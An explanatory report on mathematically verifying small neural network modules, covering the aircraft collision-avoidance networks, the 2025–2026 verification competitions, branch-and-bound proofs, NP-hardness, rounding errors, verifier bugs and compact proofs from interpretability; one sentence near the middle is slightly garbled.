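# Verifying small, separable AI modules, and whether the methods can be ready in time

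## What is a small AI module, and what would it mean to verify one?

Neural network verification is a branch of computer science in which researchers try to prove mathematically what a trained network will and will not do. It grew out of formal methods, the techniques engineers use to show that a chip or a piece of control software meets its requirements in every case, including cases nobody thought to test. The computation needed for such proofs grows quickly with the size of the network, and the largest AI systems are far too large to verify this way. Some researchers therefore hope to get part of the benefit by building AI out of small parts, or isolating small parts inside a large system, and proving things about those parts.

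### Networks and their size

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer (a "neuron") multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights, sums the results, adds another fixed number called a bias, and passes the total through a non-linear function. In verification work, that function is usually the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights and biases, which are together called the network's parameters.

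Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, gives two examples with thirteen parameters each. Both have two inputs, three ReLU units and one output. One of them computes

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂),

which is exactly the larger of the two inputs: the last two terms always come to x₂, and the first adds the difference when x₁ is larger. The other network has the same shape but messier weights, such as 0.33 and −1.03, the sort of values training leaves behind. It returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. That looks like an approximate maximum, though Bollig remarks that it is less clear what this network computes.

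Thirteen parameters is tiny even for this field, where "small" runs from tens of parameters to a few million. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, as test cases for understanding a model completely. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on an annual contest between verifiers, which are programs that try to prove that a network meets a stated requirement or to find an input that violates it. Most of the networks in that contest had between a few thousand and a few million parameters, though one image classifier had 138 million. By comparison, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion.

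### A controller, a guard and a circuit

In this report, a module is a part of an AI system with its own inputs and outputs. It is separable if someone can state and check its behaviour through those inputs and outputs alone, without analysing the rest of the system. This is much easier for some modules than for others.

Verification works best for a standalone controller. ACAS Xu, a long-standing test problem for verifiers, is a set of 45 networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft to prevent collisions. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. It takes five numbers describing the state of the aircraft and outputs five scores, and the advisory with the lowest score is chosen. Each property to be proved specifies a range for each input and the outputs that are acceptable within those ranges, which can be done without knowing anything about the engines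 or the radio. There are ten properties. Four are tested on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 separate problems. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the original attempts took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished; the 2025 verification contest allowed 116 seconds for each problem.

A guard, meaning a small network that screens what goes into or comes out of a larger system, is harder to separate from other components. The same contest includes safeNLP, a pair of networks with about 4,000 parameters each, which *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes again. One recognises when a user is asking a chatbot whether it is a robot, which matters because EU legislation requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human. The other deals with medical questions, where a chatbot might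 give harmful advice. Both depend on a language model called Sentence-BERT to convert each sentence into numbers, and the small network then classifies the resulting point in a 30-dimensional space. To get a property they could prove, the designers took a sentence, generated misspellings and rewordings of it, drew the smallest box that held all the resulting points, and asked for a proof that the network gives the right class everywhere in the box. They suggest using verified networks of this kind to screen the inputs of larger systems, and the same design could screen outputs.

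*ANTONIO* (2023), an earlier paper on the same approach, explains that only the small classifier on top of the language model was verified because the best verifier at the time could handle a few hundred thousand units, and language models were far larger. The proof covers points in a space, but the meaning of each point depends on Sentence-BERT, which the proof leaves out, so the guard is separable as a classifier of points but not as a classifier of sentences. *NLP Verification* (2024) adds that a verified region may contain very few real sentences, or none, in which case the proof is valid but close to worthless.

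Training can produce modules that nobody designed. A subset of a network's components may end up doing one job more or less on its own, and researchers call such a subset a circuit. ARC found a small one in a 432-parameter network trained to locate the second-largest number in a list of ten. The network reads the list one number at a time, updating sixteen internal values at each step. Two of these values receive almost no input from the other fourteen. One holds roughly the largest number before the latest one (or zero if every earlier number was negative), and the other holds the amount by which the latest number raised that maximum.

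The circuit is only approximately separate, because its incoming weights are close to zero but not zero. The errors from ignoring them grow as the analysis moves on to neurons that depend on the earlier ones. ARC's researchers extended the circuit to five neurons and then got stuck, because most of the remaining eleven have denser connections. So a circuit may be separable only to a degree, even in a network small enough to print on a page. Showing that part of a large language model is separate enough is much harder.

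### Specifications, and verifiers that can be trusted

Verification requires a specification, a precise statement of which outputs are allowed for which inputs. Engineers can write one for a collision-avoidance network, but they mostly can't for an image classifier. As Bollig observes, anyone who could write down exactly which pictures show a dog would probably not need the network. In practice, people specify narrower properties. They may ask for robustness, so that a small change to an image does not change its label, or for fairness, so that a loan decision stays the same when only the applicant's gender or ethnicity differs. They may also ask that a small network give the same answers as the large one it is meant to replace. Each of these properties is worth having but leaves a lot out; for example, a classifier that labels every picture "dog" is perfectly robust.

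A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every question put to it. Soundness alone is easy to get, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. It is harder to be sound and still give definite answers. PyRAT, a French tool that came third in the 2025 contest, is sound in general and complete for ReLU networks, according to its developers. SobolBox, which came seventh, samples inputs in a carefully spread-out pattern and reports that the property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer calls that answer "high-confidence but unsound".

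In the contest, a correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. Verifiers have bugs, like any other software, so the organisers also include problems in which every property is false but the input that breaks it (the counterexample) is deliberately hard to find. A tool that reports a proof on one of these problems very likely has a bug.

### What exactly gets claimed

Bollig's messier network is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the specification is that the output must lie within 0.1 of the larger input, for all inputs between 0 and 10. The network meets this at the sample inputs (3, 2) and (4, 9). Its weights imply that the output stays within 0.07 of the larger input everywhere except in a thin wedge where x₁ is more than about eleven times x₂. In that wedge one of the three ReLU units switches off, which removes a correction, and the error grows. For the inputs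 10 and 0 the output is 10.853, so the network fails the specification.

So the claim that the property holds for every input is false, and (10, 0) is a counterexample. Most verifiers check this kind of claim. It covers every input in a region and involves no probabilities, so a single counterexample in the region makes it false.

The network violates the specification on about 3.8 per cent of the square, so one can still prove a weaker claim, that it is right on at least 96 per cent of inputs drawn uniformly from the square. A claim that average accuracy is at least some figure allows for some failures, but it needs a stated distribution of inputs. It also does not rule out failures on the inputs where they would do the most harm, and an attacker who can choose the inputs will choose them from the wedge where the network fails.

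Finally, a claim can be an estimate, such as that this network fails on roughly 3.8 per cent of inputs. The arithmetic is exact for this network, but in a larger one the same kind of reasoning needs approximations. The result is then a best guess deduced from the weights, with no guarantee that the true rate lies above or below it. ARC deduced in this way that a ten-parameter network errs about once in 13,000 inputs, very close to the rate it measured by running the network. Such an estimate can be very useful, even though it isn't a proof.

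Ordinary testing differs from all three because its evidence comes only from the inputs somebody ran. Thirty random tests of Bollig's network would all pass nearly a third of the time. In general, if a module fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n tests without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a note addressed especially to surgeons, takes this "rule of three" from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, and warns against calling a technique safe because no complication has occurred so far. At the same confidence level, three hundred passing tests rule out only failure rates above about 1 per cent, and ruling out rates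 above one in a million takes about three million.

Three million runs take little computing for a small network. The harder problems are that somebody has to know the right answer for each run, and that the bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests, so it doesn't cover a sensor that starts to drift or users who search for inputs that fail. A proof over a whole region covers those cases too, as long as the inputs stay inside the region.

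Testing is still needed. In *Verification of the learned model*, guidance published by the University of York, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson advise engineers to turn each requirement into both tests and mathematical properties, and to check that the properties matter where the module will be used. They note that, for a self-driving car, robustness to changes in image contrast matters less than robustness to changes in the weather. However, contrast is much easier to write as a formula.

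### Why anyone wants AI made of small parts

The sociologist Charles Perrow investigated the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and concluded that major accidents are close to unavoidable in some systems if they run long enough. The parts of these systems interact in complex ways that operators do not foresee, and they are also tightly coupled, so that trouble in one has large effects on others. In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) apply this to AI, and their best example is machine translation. Early systems ran through several separate steps, and developers put a sanity check on each, which flagged problems before they could spread. A single network that does the whole job has no separate steps to check. They also consider connecting a language model to a self-driving car, and advise loosening the coupling, for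 instance with a screen that asks the user to confirm each operation.

This is a stronger argument for checkpoints than for small modules. Perrow's accidents happen when several faults, each harmless alone, coincide. A system of many small parts that constantly interact could be prone to such accidents even if each part had been proved correct.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes thinking of advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each doing a bounded task. Complex services are assembled from specialised ones, with some services coordinating the rest. Much writing on advanced AI had instead pictured a single agent that pursued its own goals and rewrote itself as it went. Translation is again an example of a bounded task, since it ends once the translated text is returned. Drexler argued that a stable product made for one purpose lends itself to extensive testing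 before release, while a system that keeps modifying itself does not.

Drexler's services have clear boundaries, but they need not be small. The translation service might draw on deep knowledge of philosophy and geophysics, and its inner workings might stay opaque. Drexler thought it could be kept to its task without a formal specification. The proposal supports separability, but other people added the idea of formal proof.

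The main objection to this is that AI development has moved away from separate modules. End-to-end networks replaced the translation pipelines because they translated better, and since 2019 single language models have taken over summarising, coding, answering medical questions and many other tasks that each used to need a separate system. Assemblies of narrow models have mostly failed to keep up. A plausible reason, which Drexler's own example illustrates, is that knowledge of one subject helps with tasks in another, and a module trained only on its own task lacks that knowledge. Even the safeNLP guard depends on a language model to turn sentences into something it can classify.

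As an argument against replacing general models wholesale with small verified parts, this seems to me-free of any good answer at present.

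## How is a property proved for every possible input, and how large a module can be handled?

Small modules still suit some jobs, such as collision avoidance. Testing cannot cover every possible input to such a module, so verifiers search the specified region of inputs for a counterexample. If they search the whole region and find none, the property holds for every input in it.

The search has to check whole regions at a time to cover infinitely many points. Most verifiers alternate between two steps. They compute bounds on the network's output over a region, and where those bounds are too loose to show whether the property holds, they split the problem into smaller cases and compute new bounds for each.

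### Bounding and splitting

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, two ReLU units, and the output

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Suppose the specification is y ≤ 2.5. A counterexample would be a point in the square where y exceeds 2.5.

Interval arithmetic is the check that needs the least computation. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so each unit outputs something between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. This bound is correct but too loose to help, because interval arithmetic treats the two units as unrelated. x₁ + x₂ reaches 2 only when x₂ = 1, and x₁ − x₂ reaches 2 only when x₂ = −1, so they can't both reach 2 on the same input.

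Straight lines keep track of this connection. Between −2 and 2, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the line (z + 2)/2, which touches it at both ends. (For a unit whose input runs from a negative number l to a positive number u, the line is u(z − l)/(u − l).) Putting the line in place of each unit gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel, and the limit drops from 4 to 3. Bound propagation carries this kind of calculation through a network layer by layer, for the whole region at once. Where a unit feeds into the next layer with a negative weight, the verifier needs a line below the ReLU instead, and any line αz with α between 0 and 1 works. Some choices of α give much tighter limits than others. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the annual contest in both 2025 and 2026, tunes the α values by gradient ascent, which is related to the procedure used to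 train networks.

A limit of 3 still doesn't prove y ≤ 2.5, so the verifier splits. It picks the unit with input x₁ + x₂ and considers the two signs separately:

- If x₁ + x₂ is negative, that unit outputs 0. Only the other unit is left, so y is at most 2 and this case is finished.
- If x₁ + x₂ is zero or more, then y = x₁ + x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Using the line for the remaining unit still gives a limit of 3, so this case needs another split. If x₁ − x₂ is also zero or more, y = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If it is negative, y = x₁ + x₂, again at most 2.

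These cases cover the whole square, so the property holds. The true maximum is 2, which the network reaches whenever x₁ = 1. This procedure is called branch and bound. Here it needed three final cases instead of the four possible combinations of signs, because one limit was tight enough to prove the property for one case without splitting it further. On larger networks, nearly all the reduction in work comes from settling cases early in this way.

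A verifier can also split the input region. Dividing the square into four horizontal strips, each 0.5 tall, lowers the straight-line limit to 2.3 for the inner strips and 2.4 for the outer ones, which proves the property without splitting any units. This works well with a handful of inputs but badly with thousands of pixels, because the number of boxes doubles with each pixel whose range is halved. PyRAT, for instance, splits inputs on small problems and units on larger ReLU networks.

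A verifier that never splits is sound but incomplete. SuperSimple, an entrant in the 2026 contest, works this way to serve as a baseline. It searches for a counterexample, then tries bound propagation, and stops if neither settles the property. On the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, it proved 54 of the 139 properties that hold. Five tools that also split proved all 139.

### Why the worst case is exponential

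A unit is undecided if its input can be positive in one part of the region and negative in another. With n undecided units, there may be 2ⁿ combinations of signs, and each is a separate linear problem. An ACAS Xu network has 300 units, so if all of them were undecided, there could be 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, gave a reason to doubt that any cleverer method always escapes this growth. They showed how to turn 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in computer science, into a question about a ReLU network. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause comes out true. Write true as 1 and false as 0. Then 1 − x computes "not x", and

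1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

equals 1 if at least one of the three inputs is 1, and 0 if all of them are 0. Adding up the results for n clauses gives n exactly when every clause is true. A verifier that could always tell quickly whether this network can output n would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly. The puzzles are NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed solution quickly, but every known method of finding one takes exponentially long on the worst puzzles, and a fast method would also crack a great many other problems that have resisted for decades.

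Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired gaps in the original 2017 proof. One gap involved fractions. A network's inputs can be fractions, so the construction needs an extra part that forces each input to be very nearly 0 or 1. In the 2017 proof, this part computes ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for some tiny ε and requires the result to lie between 0 and ε. But x = 0.5 gives 0, so it is wrongly allowed. Requiring the result to equal ε exactly would leave only 0 and 1.

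The other gap was in the claim that a counterexample is quick to check. In principle, the only counterexamples might have been numbers too long to write down. Sälzer and Lange solve this by guessing which units are on and which are off, which makes every remaining constraint linear. Computers solve linear constraints efficiently, and if a solution exists, there is one of manageable length.

This argument also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLU units. If that number stays below a fixed limit, verification takes only polynomial time, however many inputs the network has. The problem remains NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and even for networks whose weights and biases take only three values (one negative, one positive and zero).

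So small modules have a theoretical advantage, but the difficulty depends on the number of undecided units, and NP-completeness describes only the hardest networks of a given size. On the aircraft networks, Katz and colleagues often had to split on only about a tenth of the units before the tighter bounds settled the rest.

### The aircraft networks, in 2017 and now

ACAS Xu was the first realistic system to be verified this way. An earlier design stored its advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which worried engineers because certified aircraft hardware has little memory. The 45 networks that replace the table take up less than three megabytes. But they also respond to every input between the table's entries, and testing them on 1.5 million simulated encounters, as engineers had previously done for certification, leaves most of those inputs unchecked.

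Dedicated verifiers at the time could handle a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Reluplex, the program that gave the 2017 paper its name, extends the simplex method, a classic algorithm for linear problems. It starts from values that may contradict some of the ReLUs and repairs them one by one. It splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. In a trial on eight simple properties, with a four-hour limit on each, Reluplex settled all eight, each within 93 seconds. The commercial optimiser Gurobi settled three and ran out of time whenever it needed to split. Two of the four general-purpose logic solvers in the trial settled none.

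The ten properties that engineers cared about were much harder. For one of them, about a distant and much slower intruder, Reluplex took about 110 hours to prove the property for 41 networks, and it timed out on the other four. The table below compares Reluplex's results on the six single-network properties with PyRAT's results in the 2026 contest. The comparison assumes that the contest lists its problems in the order of the properties, which the pattern of answers supports.

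| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | PyRAT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | proved in 5.4 hours | proved in 3.2 seconds |
| 6 | proved in 50 hours | proved in 10.3 seconds |
| 7 | no answer | counterexample in 1.8 seconds |
| 8 | counterexample in 11 hours | counterexample in 1.4 seconds |
| 9 | proved in 28 hours | proved in 2.1 seconds |
| 10 | proved in 5.5 hours | proved in 1.6 seconds |

The four proofs became about 6,000 to 47,000 times faster in nine years. Some of the speedup comes from hardware. Reluplex was a proof of concept built on a general linear-programming library, while today's leading tools run bound propagation on graphics processors, which can bound many cases at once. Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems in 2026. α,β-CROWN took less than 2.5 seconds on most of them, not counting 5.6 seconds to start up.

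Property 7 requires that the network never advise a strong turn when the two aircraft are far apart vertically. In 2017, Reluplex could not prove or disprove this property, which turns out to be false.

A counterexample can reveal a fault in the specification rather than the network. The counterexample to property 8 showed that the network disagreed with the lookup table, and the developers planned to fix this by retraining. Property 2 failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested, but the engineers decided that the behaviour was acceptable. The property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scored advice when the intruder is far away and slow. However, the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, and the specification did not allow for that.

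### The width of the region

Katz and colleagues also tested how proof time depends on the size of the input region when the network stays the same. For one ACAS Xu network and one input, they checked whether the advice stays the same when each of the five input values changes by at most δ. The proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01, 221 seconds for 0.025, 1,331 seconds for 0.05 and 14,560 seconds (about four hours) for 0.1, so a region ten times as wide took roughly 2,400 times as long.

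The two-unit example shows why. If each input can move by at most 0.25 from the point (0.5, 0), neither unit's input can become negative, so both units stay on, y equals 2x₁ exactly, and there are no cases to split. Over the full square, both units are undecided. Widening a region adds undecided units, and each one can double the number of cases.

A verifier can also check robustness around every input at once, instead of around one chosen point. The check compares two copies of the network, which doubles the number of units, and must cover the entire input space. In 2017 this worked only on small networks.

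### What verifiers can handle in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* has the most recent broad comparison of verification tools. Thirteen tools competed on cloud machines of equal cost. The regular track had 3,373 problems, grouped into 24 sets of related problems called benchmarks. A tool could earn up to 100 points on each benchmark, and it received all 100 if no other tool scored higher.

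| Tool | Score (maximum 2,400) | Problems solved | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 (94%) | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 (92%) | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 (79%) | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 (78%) | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 (59%) | 0 |
| SuperSimple (no splitting) | 665.3 | 1,551 (46%) | 14 |

α,β-CROWN's 94 per cent depends partly on the mix of problems. Almost a third come from safeNLP, the small sentence classifiers that could act as guards for a chatbot, and the two best tools solved all 1,080 of those problems. Without them, α,β-CROWN's score falls to 91 per cent. However, several image benchmarks exclude problems that plain bound propagation can already prove, so those sets are harder than a typical sample would be.

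A property also counts as "solved" if the verifier shows that it is false. α,β-CROWN produced 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. More than half of the counterexamples were for safeNLP, where 662 of the 1,080 boxes contain a point that the guard misclassifies, even though the designers had trained the guards on difficult points from such boxes. Some of those points may not correspond to any sentence, but the shortcoming here is still in the guards rather than the verifier.

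The next table gives the winner's results on some of the benchmarks. Where time limits vary within a benchmark, it shows the average.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Region in each problem | Time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | every state within set bounds | about 90 s | 12 of 12 |
| safeNLP guards | 4,000 | 30 | box around variants of one sentence | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
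| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | ranges of distance, angle and speed | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | the whole input square | about 10 min | 32 of 32 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | one image, each pixel ± 1/255 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | surroundings of one image | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
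| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | one image, with one to all pixels altered | 20 min | 18 of 18 |

Parameter count is a poor predictor of whether a network can be verified. The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters, but they have only two inputs and most of their weights are zero. The vision transformers are about a thousandth of that size, yet the winner fails on more than a third of their problems. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, contain several kinds of non-linear operation besides ReLU, and each kind needs its own bounds.

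VGGNet-16 is the largest network in the contest, but each of its 18 properties covers only a single photograph and altered versions of it, so it doesn't prove that size no longer matters. The published description doesn't state how much a pixel may change. Other image benchmarks do state their limits, which are tiny. MetaRoom tests object recognition for indoor robots, using networks of up to 7.4 million parameters. It allows the camera to move by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turn by 0.00025 degrees. The winner solved 99 of those 100 problems. For the vision transformers, pixels may change by 1/255, which is a single brightness step. The images within that limit make up about one part in 10⁶⁴⁶⁸ of the space of possible images, though nearly all of that space is noise that no camera would record.

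Results are poor when the regions around images are wider. The traffic-sign benchmark uses networks with between 0.9 and 1.8 million parameters, most of them restricted to +1 or −1, and allows changes of between 1 and 15 to every pixel value. No tool proved any of the 45 properties, though α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 and left the other nine unresolved.

The winner failed to solve 209 problems in the regular track, and 207 of these involve networks that process or generate images. Vision transformers account for 77 of them, CIFAR-100 classifiers for 40, and three more sets of image classifiers for between 22 and 28 each. The winner solved essentially all the problems involving controllers and small guards within the time limits. So for a module with a few inputs and a few thousand parameters, the hard part is now writing a specification worth proving.

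The field's rate of progress is harder to judge. Kaulen and colleagues reported on seven tools and 16 regular benchmarks in 2025, and a year later there were 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won both times, while NeuralSAT fell from second place to fourth. Vibecheck, a new tool written with an AI coding agent, replaced it in second place. VGGNet-16 moved from the extended track to the regular track, which only includes benchmarks that at least half the participants vote for. These results don't show how fast the tools are improving, because the problems change each year. The organisers list fixed benchmarks for tracking progress among their ideas for later editions. Individual techniques still bring large gains. For example, a method added to α,β-CROWN in 2025 discards parts of a region that are already settled, which cut running time by more than half on networks used to certify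 that a controller is stable.

### Training a network to be verifiable

Two networks can compute the same function and still differ in how hard they are to verify. In Bollig's lecture notes, the network that computes the maximum exactly uses two of its three units to carry x₂ to the output, and both are undecided whenever x₂ can be either positive or negative. The contest benchmark Relusplitter deliberately rewrites networks so that they behave as before but have more undecided units. NeuralSAT, PyRAT and several other tools failed on some of its 120 problems, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved them all.

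Certified training adapts the network to the bounding method by pushing its weights towards values for which even crude bounds are tight. Ordinary training rewards a network for giving the right answer on each example, whereas certified training draws a box of inputs around the example, computes bounds on the outputs over the whole box, and penalises the network if the worst output the bounds allow would be wrong.

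Networks trained this way are less accurate. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* describes six classifiers trained with a recent method of this kind. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, a network trained to withstand changes of 2/255 per pixel classifies 83.5 per cent of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN can prove that it is both right and robust on 66.0 per cent. Training the same architecture to withstand 8/255 lowers those figures to 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. Conventional networks, which have no guarantee, exceed 95 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, so training for even the weaker guarantee lowers accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

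Certified training does not remove the need for splitting either. With 1,000 seconds allowed for each image, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 problems. A wider version of the 2/255 network is slightly more accurate, at 85.4 per cent, but the property was proved for a smaller share of images, 60.3 per cent. Timeouts could explain the whole drop, since they rose from 6.6 to 14.3 per cent of the images. Kaulen, who proposed this benchmark, argues that better training is of limited value if the guarantees it is meant to provide take too much computation to establish.

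These figures are for image classifiers, which have thousands of inputs. Verification is much easier for a designer who builds a small controller from scratch and can choose its architecture, training and input ranges than for someone who has to verify a finished network as it stands.

### When the arithmetic is not exact

Most of these proofs treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers work with a limited number of digits. In the usual 64-bit format, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004, so a network that adds those two numbers meets the specification "at most 0.3" in the proof but violates it when it runs. The result can also depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers, so the same network may behave slightly differently on different hardware.

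Verifiers have the same problem with their own calculations. Reluplex could need millions of steps on a large network, and exact fractions would have slowed it down at least tenfold, so it used floating-point numbers. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt the equations if the error exceeded one in a million. The Reluplex paper concedes that these checks increase confidence in the results but don't guarantee soundness.

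The contest organisers had to face this problem in 2026. In earlier years they accepted a counterexample if it broke the specification to within a small tolerance. But a tolerance changes the question. A property can be true as written and false once its limits are relaxed slightly, so one tool could submit a correct proof and another an acceptable counterexample to the same property. The new rules work as follows:

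- The counterexample's input must lie inside the specified region, with no tolerance.
- The organisers compute the output themselves, using a fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime, on an ordinary processor.
- If that output breaks the specification exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that reported a proof loses points.
- If it breaks the specification only with a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the result does not count against tools that reported a proof.

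This makes the verdicts reproducible, but they still depend on the computer because the reference program also rounds, as the organisers acknowledge.

Someone deploying a module has better remedies than a tolerance. A verifier can round every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that rounding can only loosen the limits. PyRAT's developers promise soundness under floating-point arithmetic, but only on ordinary processors, and the leading tools get much of their speed from graphics processors. Engineers can also prove a stricter limit than they need. Branch and bound showed that the two-unit network's output never exceeds 2, which is 0.5 below the specified limit of 2.5, and no plausible rounding error in so small a network is close to 0.5. Rounding errors build up in a deep network, so someone would have to work out how large they can get on the chip that will run it.

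### When the verifier is wrong

Wrong answers also come from ordinary bugs. In the 2026 contest, Agate, a new, unfinished tool, got 955 penalties because a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT got 86 of its 94 penalties on the safeNLP benchmark, and without them it would have finished third. The organisers count missing counterexamples together with wrong answers, so these figures do not show how many proofs were false.

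A false proof is a worse failure than an invalid counterexample, and harder to notice. Anyone can detect an invalid counterexample by running the network on it. But the organisers usually don't know whether a property is true, so they discover a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. That would rarely happen on the vision transformer benchmark, because its designers removed every problem for which they could find a counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems in that benchmark, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may be better on transformers, or some of its proofs may be false, since it received ten penalties on other benchmarks, three of them on ACAS Xu.

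Some tools report that a property holds without proving it. SobolBox is one, and NNV and its successor n2v can fall back on a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. Anyone who relies on a verifier's output needs to know which method produced it.

Problems with known answers help to expose bugs. For one contest benchmark, SAT ReLU, the designer generated 100 logic puzzles, half of them solvable, and used the NP-completeness argument to encode them as networks. SuperSimple got 14 penalties on this benchmark. The specification language was another source of error. Its first version had no precisely defined syntax, so each team wrote its own program to read the files, and the tools differed subtly in what they accepted. In principle, a verifier could then correctly prove a different property from the one the engineer wrote. A new version with a formal grammar came out in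 2026, along with ready-made programs to read it.

A more thorough remedy is to check the verifier's reasoning each time instead of trusting it, which requires the verifier to output a proof certificate along with its answer. A certificate for the two-unit network would list the three cases and the inequalities to add up in each. When both units are on, for example, y = 2x₁, and doubling the known limit x₁ ≤ 1 gives y ≤ 2, which rules out any y above 2.5. A checker only has to confirm that the cases cover the whole region and that the sums are right. It can be much shorter than a modern verifier, and it can use exact fractions, which removes the verifier's rounding errors. It cannot remove the deployed network's rounding errors or establish that the specification is right.

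Katz and colleagues named checkable proofs as a goal in 2017, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* still describes requiring them from every tool as a longer-term aim. One obstacle is length, because a proof has to account for every case the verifier closed, whereas a counterexample is a single input. Reluplex made about 1.5 million splits for the distant-intruder property alone.

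## Does understanding how a module works make its proof shorter?

Branch and bound doesn't use any understanding of how a network gets its answers, which is one reason its proofs can run to millions of cases. That understanding might come from mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to reverse-engineer the algorithm a network has learned from its weights. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether such understanding makes proofs shorter.

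One way to prove that a network is right on at least some percentage of a finite set of inputs is to run it on every one. The record of that computation is a proof, and it gives the exact accuracy, but for most tasks it is far too long. Weaker claims need less computation. Proving that accuracy is at least 0 per cent takes none, and running the network on half the inputs and finding every answer right proves at least 50 per cent with half the computation. These proofs don't require any understanding of how the network works. Someone who has that understanding should be able to prove a higher accuracy with the same amount of computation, because the network presumably handles many inputs in the same way, and a single check can then cover all of them.

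### Cost and tightness

Gross and colleagues judge a proof by the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it and by its tightness, which is the accuracy proved divided by the true accuracy. For example, a proof of 70 per cent accuracy for a network that is right 99.9 per cent of the time has a tightness of about 0.70. Checking a compact proof takes far fewer operations than running the network on every input.

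Each proof consists of a program that reads the weights and returns a percentage, and a handwritten mathematical argument that this percentage never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The argument is short and applies to every network of the same design, so nearly all the time a proof takes is spent running the program. A mistaken explanation of the network can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false, because the program uses the worst case for everything in the weights that the explanation leaves out. The time a proof takes doesn't include the time researchers spend finding the explanation, which can easily exceed the time the proof saves.

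A module can perform well on average and still fail in the most harmful cases. Filan raised this point in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, a 2025 podcast interview. Gross replied that the proofs divide the inputs into cases and bound the worst result in each. One can therefore give dangerous cases more weight, or allow no failures at all, without changing the method, though the bounds may then be much worse.

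### The largest of four numbers

The networks in the experiment are trained to output the largest of K numbers. In the main version, K is 4 and each number is a whole number from 0 to 63, so there are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random starting points. Each is a transformer stripped down to a single attention step, with about 8,300 parameters and no ReLU units. On average, they get 99.92 per cent of inputs right.

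In the attention step, the network scores each of the four numbers and converts the scores into weights that add up to one. Each number then contributes, in proportion to its weight, to 64 output values, one for each possible answer. The network picks the answer with the highest value. So the calculation splits into an attention path, which sets the weights, and an output path, which determines what each number contributes. A direct path also carries the last number in the sequence straight to the output.

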